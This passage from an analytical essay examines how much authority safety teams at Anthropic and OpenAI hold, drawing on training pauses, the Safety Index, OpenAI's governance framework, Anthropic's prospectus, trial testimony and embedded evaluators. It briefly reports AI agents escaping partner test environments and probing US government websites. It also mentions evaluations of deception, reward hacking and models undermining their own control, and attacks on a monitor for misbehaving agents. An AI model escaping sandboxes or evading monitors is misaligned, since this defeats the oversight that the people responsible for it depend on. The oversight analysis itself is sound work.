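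Anthropic also seems to have paused some training earlier in the year. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic's models had got out of test environments run by outside partners, and the company responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and pausing non-essential training. Yet Anthropic told Axios for *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier pause. The accidents may have had more to do with badly configured partner systems than with guardrails, but a company confident in its guardrails would have had less reason to stop any training.

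### Amodei's nine decisions

The story of Mythos comes from a list of nine decisions that Amodei posted on X on 21 October. He said these decisions had hurt Anthropic commercially but had made AI safer. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a backlash over its leaked AI safety bill. Constantin reports that Calvin thought the response still avoided the central question. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

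Besides Mythos, he cited the company's role in passing California's safety law, its refusal to serve firms under Chinese control, and biological safeguards so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Some of these are easy to check, since customers notice when a model refuses ordinary biology questions and legislators know which companies supported a bill. The Mythos delay is harder to check because only Anthropic knows exactly when it first had the model and how soon it could otherwise have sold it.

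Amodei chose the nine cases himself and had good reason to choose flattering ones. Nine costly decisions would show that Anthropic's safety staff were extremely influential if they had asked for ten, but if they had asked for ninety, they would usually have lost. The list also does little to answer Calvin, because a company can delay a dangerous model and still handle criticism of a draft law badly.

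In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. That seems a better starting assumption than Amodei's list, although it doesn't show which category Mythos belongs in.

### Other reasons to wait

A company that can't finish a product on time may prefer to blame safety. This is a serious possibility for the open-weight model, which was already late, and for Anthropic's pretraining delay, since large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons. It is less likely for Mythos, because partners could use the model for months, so it was at least working. However, the version released in June was safer than the original, and a company could describe the same engineering work as a safety delay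 or as finishing the product. OpenAI may not have been ready to launch Astra in August anyway. Unfinished work can't explain the September pause, which stopped training already under way.

**Scarce compute.** Aamir Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A training pause nine days later could have freed some chips for paying customers, which would have offset some of the loss from pausing. But the shortage probably did not cause the pause, because the accident came first and the restart depended on repairs. Demand for Astra cannot explain the August pause, which came before Astra's launch.

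A chip shortage is a more plausible explanation for Mythos's limited release. Serving a new top model to everyone takes many chips, so a company short of them might well start with a few partners. Evidence of how many spare chips Anthropic had that spring would help to settle this. A shortage could also have postponed its next pretraining run, and an ordinary delivery problem could easily cause a six-week delay.

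OpenAI announced the September pause only hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI had stopped the affected run five days before announcing the pause, so embarrassment over the websites cannot explain the first stop. But it could easily explain why the company extended the pause to all its most capable models and made it public.

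In August, OpenAI told the White House in advance that it planned to delay Astra, in the same week that officials briefed companies on a framework for evaluating models before release. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered the information. Government pressure on Anthropic is harder to trace. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that by late June investors were worried about delays controlled by the government. Officials may have had a say in when Mythos came out. In November, Anthropic was asking for stricter laws than Congress had passed, so government pressure is a poor explanation for its delays that month.

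OpenAI's August post reassured the public after an alarming break-in. For Anthropic, publicity is part of its declared strategy. Amodei hopes to influence competitors by "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", and he presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration that it believes in the laws he proposes. Delays can serve these purposes only if people hear about them, so Anthropic has a reason to announce nearly every one. It has no similar reason to publicise the requests it refused.

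Anthropic's share sale may help explain its pretraining delay, which Amodei revealed less than two weeks after the shares began trading. A company about to sell shares has reasons both to delay and to press on. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios in June that the threat of government-controlled delays was "hugely bearish" for AI companies, and investors may dislike voluntary delays for the same reason. But an accident like the Hugging Face break-in just before a listing would be worse. Knowing when Anthropic made the decision would help, because delaying the training before the sale would have put the share price at greater risk. The sale is a weaker explanation in the case of Mythos, which was released five months before the listing. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares in 2026 and had a commercial reason to avoid a second break-in, whatever its safety teams thought.

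These explanations matter more for some delays than for others. Almost any company would stop to make repairs after a public accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of companies with a strong safety team would pause after a break-in, and 60% of those with a weak one. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that a company's team was strong would raise that estimate to only 60% after a pause. Now suppose 20% of strong-team companies and 5% of weak-team companies would delay a training run as a precaution. An announcement of such a delay, if true, would raise the same reader's estimate from 50% to 80%.

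But if 30% of the remaining runs start late for ordinary reasons, and companies attribute half of those delays to safety, the estimate drops to 62%. Anthropic's pretraining delay could therefore be much stronger evidence than OpenAI's September pause or only slightly stronger, depending on whether Amodei's explanation is accurate.

### Fears that profit will win

Six days before Amodei's essay appeared, Axios published what more than two dozen sources had told it about the companies' approach to risk. One of their fears was that executives would choose profit over safety. Because these fears are about what executives might do, they do not show that a company overruled its safety team in a particular case. But so many sources are harder to dismiss than a single disgruntled employee, even if some of them had heard the same stories.

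Both companies say they have already given up money or time for safety. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. These statements are compatible with the fears in the Axios report, because a company can accept a delay of eleven days or six weeks and still refuse one that would make it lose the lead.

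The companies' leaders also acknowledge the competitive pressure against delays. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, so it wants shared rules. Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies. Amodei considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

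Anthropic may face a harder test in January 2027, when it decides whether to extend its pretraining delay. If a competitor has just released a better model and Anthropic's safety staff still want more time, waiting will put the company at a much greater competitive disadvantage than it did in November.

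## Self-reports with and without legal penalties

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its new security rules had come at "great cost". If that was an exaggeration, the company risked little more than embarrassment. Companies also describe their safety work in documents and courtrooms where a false statement can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a prosecution. These accounts deserve more trust, but a company can often leave out an awkward fact without stating a false one. The consequences of an omission depend on the setting.

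| Kind of statement | If it is false | If it leaves something out | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | Embarrassment, if anyone finds out | Possibly a lower grade | The survey's designers |
| Framework under a safety law | Legal penalties | Usually nothing, unless the law required the missing item | Legislators and regulators |
| Share prospectus | Lawsuits by investors, action by regulators | The same, if the gap makes the rest misleading | Securities rules and the company's lawyers |
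| Sworn testimony | Prosecution for perjury | Usually nothing, unless a lawyer asks | Lawyers for both sides |

### Survey answers and the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They based the grades on public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

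The governance and accountability domain has four indicators. One covers whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments that put safety ahead of profit. The other three cover how much of the company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether staff can safely use it in practice. A good governance grade is therefore mostly evidence that employees can raise concerns, which is different from having the power to stop a launch.

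When the experts graded the companies' safety frameworks, they criticised OpenAI for letting leadership override its Safety Advisory Group, and Meta for giving its board no power over deployment. They found that xAI had no defined decision-maker and no advisory or oversight body. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

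The Future of Life Institute emailed its 35 questions to the nine companies on 20 April 2026, and five answered. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the first edition. The table combines the new grades with those the institute published in December 2025.

| Company | Answered in 2026? | Governance grade, winter 2025 | Governance grade, summer 2026 | Overall score, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
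|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | B | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C- | C- | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | D | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D+ | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

There seems to be no fixed rule for scoring a missing answer, and reviewers weigh the indicators within a domain as they see fit. Answering the questionnaire is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, dropping from the top mark to zero on this one would lower a company's overall score by 4.3/60, or about 0.07. xAI's missing questionnaire can therefore directly explain only a small part of the 0.52 fall in its score between the two editions, although reviewers may also have marked it down elsewhere because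 they had less information.

Reviewers also disagreed about how to judge companies when they had little information on whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of any reported retaliation. Z.ai answered the questionnaire and got an F for governance, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer it and got a D-. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would treat every missing answer as bad news. The Index's grading is less strict, so a company with something embarrassing to report may lose little by not replying.

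A company can also reply but avoid the difficult questions. When the institute asked roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research, Z.ai answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Google DeepMind also gave no number.

OpenAI admitted that it was still implementing its safety framework, and that it had no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. These answers are believable because they made OpenAI look worse than its competitors. Google DeepMind reported that its framework was fully implemented. That may well be true, but a company with a half-finished framework could have given the same answer. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented",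 but neither explained which parts were missing, although the form asked them to.

### What safety laws make companies publish

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to show how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice. Companies sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to OpenAI, California requires it to document its technical and organisational methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the EU code calls for a public summary of its safety and security framework. Regulators may therefore see a fuller version of that framework.

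OpenAI's section on responsibility is less than a page long. It makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the California law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. This information helps a regulator decide whom to fine but does little to show who can stop a launch. OpenAI gives no figures on resources.

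OpenAI's wording is vaguest where it describes decisions. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but OpenAI does not say who approves it.

| Question | What OpenAI discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises on whether a risk is acceptable? | The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, "as available and appropriate" | How often leadership rejects the advice |
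| Who approves a release? | Nothing beyond a reference to the Preparedness Framework | The name or post of the person who decides |
| What does the Safety and Security Committee do? | It receives material changes to the framework "for oversight" | Its power to halt a release |
| Who can propose changes to the framework? | The advisory group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, and several other executives | Whose proposals succeed |
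| What resources do safety teams have? | Nothing | Staff, budget and compute |

According to the fourth row, safety officials can propose changes to the framework, but OpenAI's lawyers run the process and determine which updates it needs. This gives outsiders some indication of the officials' rank. Outsiders can also use the row to check easily whether the framework is kept current as the company changes. Within about two months of the framework's publication, the head of safety systems had left and the head of preparedness had moved to other work. OpenAI promised to publish material updates, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. If the list of officials never changes, either OpenAI doesn't consider the reorganisation material or the framework no longer matches how the company works.

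One passage suggests that testers have some leverage. OpenAI wrote that it had sometimes treated a model as past a danger threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that possibility. It did so again with Astra in August. Under that practice, a tester who is unsure can trigger stronger safeguards without proving that the model is dangerous.

The penalties probably explain much of the vagueness. If OpenAI had written that its head of safety must approve every release, it would have broken its own framework the first time someone else signed off instead. Lawyers would advise vague wording whether a company's safety team was powerful or weak, so vague wording is poor evidence of the team's authority. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI is much better evidence about the committee's veto, because an official negotiating the terms wanted that power in writing.

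### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy the shares can sue if such a document contains a false statement about something important to them or leaves out a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The regulator does not vouch for the contents, as Anthropic notes on the cover.

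The same law encourages long, general warnings, because investors find it harder to argue that a company misled them about a danger it warned them of, and an unnecessary warning does the company almost no harm. A company with a powerful safety team would warn that safety work could delay its products, but so would a company that had never delayed anything. Such a warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1. However, some American courts have held that a company misleads investors if it describes a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. Statements about past events are therefore usually more informative than warnings.

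Mowshowitz, who read the full text, thinks Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. By his account, Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company is also unwilling to slow down alone. He says it will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the rest of the industry to join in any other measures.

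Five days before the filing, Amodei had posted his list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. The two accounts can both be true, since the list covers past decisions and investors care most about future ones. But Amodei's critics on X wanted proof that Anthropic had made sacrifices, while prospective shareholders wanted reassurance that it would not sacrifice their money. A promise of future sacrifices would also have given investors grounds to sue if Anthropic broke it. The prospectus may therefore understate Anthropic's willingness to accept commercial losses, and Amodei's list may overstate it.

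A more revealing passage concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. Mowshowitz reports that this is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anyone at Anthropic who wanted to slow that work for safety reasons would be arguing against the plan the company had just sold to investors, so the passage is a useful admission of how much pressure its safety officials may face.

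Safety spending and staffing are harder to find. Mowshowitz's ten main points include about $131 billion of cash on hand and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, but no figure for safety. American accounting rules require companies to report research and development spending but not to separate out safety research, so even a careful reader might not be able to work out how much goes to safety.

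The prospectus is precise about who controls the company, which investors need to know. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of the directors. The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which Anthropic will issue to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, but no right to profits. Employees other than the co-founders get a third class of shares, which vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz points out that employees could join the founders in overruling the trust, perhaps through those votes. He expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, after which the trust would take over.

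Kaplan, the last publicly known Responsible Scaling Officer, is one of those co-founders, so he shares control of the company whose models he approves. This may protect him better than anything in the safety policy, but it protects him from Amodei only if enough of the other founders side with him.

The final prospectus might also help to date Anthropic's six-week training delay, because leaving out a delay decided on before the sale would have been risky. A mention would show that Anthropic was willing to tell investors about the delay before they bought. If the prospectus omits it, Anthropic may have decided on the delay later, or its lawyers may have thought six weeks too short to matter.

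### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the trial began in Oakland in April 2026 (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The trial produced sworn evidence that would otherwise have stayed private about how much influence OpenAI's safety staff had, though the verdict does not settle that question.

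Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified for Musk's side. The Mendocino Voice reports that when OpenAI closed the team in 2024, it gave members a chance to find other jobs at the company. Campbell left because she saw no opening that would let her do the work she wanted. She also said that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

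Oaths deter lying, but people under oath can still make honest mistakes. The Mendocino Voice reported that Campbell said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband its Superalignment team, but OpenAI had done so in May 2024. Either she or the reporter seems to have confused the dates.

Exhibits can be better evidence than testimony when people wrote them before they expected a court to read them. In a deposition, Musk's lawyer read out the first page of a memo that Sutskever had written for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he confirmed in the deposition that this had been his view. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, one or more of the directors had asked him to collect supporting screenshots. The memo was therefore one-sided, but he wrote it for colleagues who could check it.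 Natasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Her experience is relevant to OpenAI's present safety committee because it also relies on briefings from leadership.

Litigants present evidence that helps them win. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, and they cared about safety largely as a subject he might have lied about. Murati's testimony that Altman had falsely said a model could skip a safety review was enough to damage his credibility. Anyone judging the safety board's authority would also want to know whether that model was eventually reviewed and how many others skipped review.

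Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit boards, at $1,500 an hour. He testified that a board could not accept the conduct Musk's side alleged over GPT-4 Turbo, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume the allegation was true, so his opinion is not evidence for it.

OpenAI's lawyers wanted the jury to see Musk as a competitor rather than a defender of safety, and he stood to gain from hindering a rival to xAI, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* points out. Under cross-examination, Musk said that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He also fought to keep xAI's safety record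 out of the trial and lost, as Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports. But Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that week that nobody had yet mentioned Grok's racist posts or sexualised images.

OpenAI's witnesses were just as selective. Its chief futurist testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company meeting for questioning his commitment to AI safety (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). The testimony may have hurt Musk with the jury, but it doesn't show how OpenAI has treated its safety staff since he left. Both sides had AI companies to protect, so neither had much reason to establish how often safety staff lose arguments in the industry.

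Witnesses don't have to volunteer such information either. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, because the lawyer can ask a follow-up question. A half-truth that could get a company sued if it appeared in a prospectus may therefore not be perjury if a witness says it under oath.

### How many people work on safety at OpenAI

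In spring 2026, OpenAI's safety headcount came up in two of these settings within weeks. OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute the names of two team leaders and a list of eight subteams and projects, but no headcount. In court on 12 May, Kolter gave his figure of about 200 people.

The institute asked a slightly different question from the one Kolter answered. It wanted a count of full-time researchers and engineers, each counted once, while he may have included people who build misuse filters or write policy. OpenAI's number under the institute's definition could therefore be much lower than 200. Still, his testimony gave outsiders a figure to compare with later ones, and he could have been prosecuted for inventing it.

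A gap in a survey is easy to misread. A reader who assumed the worst would have concluded that OpenAI had very few safety staff, but the company may prefer not to publish headcounts. Kolter's figure became public in a trial where having a large safety staff helped OpenAI's case.

Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested delays. This is much more relevant to safety authority than the headcount, which doesn't show whether any of those 200 people could delay a launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published sixteen days after his testimony, mentions neither request.

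## Evaluators placed inside the companies

The public knows about the two delays that Kolter's committee formally requested only because Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit. Embedded evaluators could reveal such facts without a lawsuit. They are outside assessors whom a company gives access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026. In the first major report from inside Anthropic, METR challenged the company's account of how much its research was speeding up.

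### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

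Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish its own risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require narrow redactions.

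In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Evaluators can read this information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

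Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first assessment under high access, though it used free tokens (the units in which companies meter model use). METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it has little need for Anthropic's money.

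### OpenAI's four pilots

Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Each evaluator works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay before publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure a model is trained on). They will see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and the raw reasoning those models write. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although outsiders know least about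 what a model is doing during internal use.

OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it asks for. But Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Nobody published such a list for the Superalignment team's requests for chips.

In Apollo Research's longer pilot, a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Apollo Research considers its right to publicly explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement.

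| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its November assessment; Anthropic supplied tokens | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers compute, devices and workspace |
| How long it lasts | Ongoing | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
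| What the company can remove from a report | Narrow redactions under the October announcement; any non-public information in the November reports | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can disclose about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Who can end it | Apparently Anthropic, at its discretion | It ends by itself; a second round needs OpenAI's agreement |

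Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments to the White House and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

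OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurances, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, because evaluators can have access to models without having access to people. Access to models may be enough to study how a model behaves, but arguments between staff and leadership take place in meetings and messages.

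### METR's first findings at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, starting about a month before Amodei's pledge. They wanted to know how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. With the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. If models improve faster, a safety team has less time to understand each one before the next arrives.

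On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

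METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could compare this with what the company told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was making its research significantly faster, though less than twice as fast, while its private central estimate was just under two and it admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

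| Date in 2026 | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in the public risk report | "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic, in the private version | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| 5 November | METR, on Anthropic's models as of 15 July | "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in its amended prospectus | Threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" |

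Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, and the company had some reason to round down because it thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it left out a doubt that would have made the risk look larger, and outsiders could not have learned of the omission without METR.

The threshold in the third row comes from Anthropic's safety policy and concerns dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the dispute was about whether a warning should already have been triggered. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that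 the company had already crossed the threshold.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether a company observes the acceleration or expects it, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations, not on observations of current models. This let it accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report had been wrong.

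Anthropic was also about to sell shares, so the timing alone does not show that METR changed the company's mind. METR had just said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold, and leaving the subject out of the prospectus would have been legally risky. Anthropic's lawyers may have insisted on the statement, but even then METR's report would have made it harder to omit.

There is better evidence that METR can get a document changed. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its argument about automated research. It then wrote a second version of its review, which anticipated changes to the report, and said it expected the public text to follow. But a company gives up less by correcting a report than by delaying a model, so this is only modest evidence of influence over decisions.

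### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to list much of the important evidence, including evidence it could not discuss.

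For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the narrow one it described in October. The two sides may have agreed on the broader terms before the work began in August. If so, the next report will show how narrow the new right is.

Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what limits the speed of AI research. The company's reason is believable in this case, because such an analysis would be valuable to a competitor. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

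Redactions have mattered less on other subjects. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot on the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

### Doubts about METR's independence

Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it had too few staff, was too close to the company, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

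The comparison with banks is also imperfect because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors if it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic invited METR and appears able to end the arrangement. METR can operate without Anthropic's money, but it needs the company's data. Chan, the former METR researcher, had made a similar complaint about ordinary testing.

METR's November reports are some evidence that it cares about more than keeping its access, since it publicly said that Anthropic had understated something. METR also seems to have started with an open mind, since Mowshowitz says its team had not expected much acceleration.

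But Amodei had been arguing since September that AI was speeding up AI research and that the industry should slow down. METR's main estimate supported his case, so the finding was less unwelcome to Anthropic than it looks. A finding that he had overruled his safety staff to protect a launch date would be a much harder test of whether METR can publish bad news and keep its place inside the company.

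### What evaluators could learn about authority

No embedded evaluator appears to have reported yet on whether a company's safety staff win internal arguments. METR's reports published by November 2026 cover models' abilities, the soundness of risk reports and the quality of monitoring. The monitoring studies come closest to addressing this question, because they test the company as well as its models. In October, for example, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, described spending three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for catching misbehaving agents. They found several new weaknesses. A follow-up on how quickly OpenAI fixed each weakness, and who resisted the fixes, would provide some evidence of the safety staff's authority.

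Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms, including how it responds to worrying behaviour, as on the model. Whether leadership listens to its safety team is surely one of those norms, so evaluators have good reason to look into it. Amodei's pledge that evaluators would verify safety commitments also seems broad enough to cover it.

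Three kinds of record would be especially useful:

- Minutes and written recommendations from launch reviews, which show what the safety team asked for before anyone knew the outcome.
- Objections that leadership rejected, with its reasons and what happened to the model afterwards.
- Requests for compute, with the amount asked for, the amount granted and how often other research teams got what they wanted.

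Companies already keep some of these records. OpenAI, for example, has committed to documenting its advisory group's decisions. METR has examined training compute and headcount at Anthropic to measure the pace of research. If that data were broken down by team, METR could calculate how much compute and how many staff went to safety, and check Anthropic's own figure for safety's share of research compute.

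Employee-like access does not guarantee that an evaluator will see any of these records. Most employees are not present when Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on a risk report, and they may never see the minutes.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps, but only if the evaluator can choose whom to interview. OpenAI has approved a list of employees for Apollo Research to talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and can get statements from the company about things they learned informally. That is a reasonable way to check rumours about a model, but a researcher who lost an argument with an executive might not want the company to know about the conversation.

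Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of a company's 200 safety staff know about an objection that leadership overruled, and that all of them would tell an evaluator who asked. An evaluator who interviews 15 of the 200 at random has a 55% chance of hearing about it. If the company leaves five of the ten off its list of approved employees, the chance drops to 33%. If it leaves off all ten, the evaluator won't hear about the objection and may honestly report finding no problems.

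A company would find it harder to filter documents unnoticed, because a missing month of minutes is easier to spot than a missing colleague. The evaluator could then publish totals, such as the number of safety objections in a year and the number that leadership accepted. A company with a right to redact non-public information could remove these totals too. But the figures would not help a competitor train a model, so Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions would not apply.

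A redaction notice would also reveal that the withheld information exists. In Dye's account, a silent company can pass for one with nothing to disclose. If an evaluator announces that the company removed a total, however, readers could reasonably be almost as suspicious as the buyers in Grossman's apple example.

One of OpenAI's terms could directly help its safety staff. Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its unredacted findings and can bring it disputes about access or redactions. An independent account of the company's alignment tests would make the committee less reliant on leadership's briefings and could give it grounds to question a launch, even if the public never reads the redacted parts.

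### The audits to come

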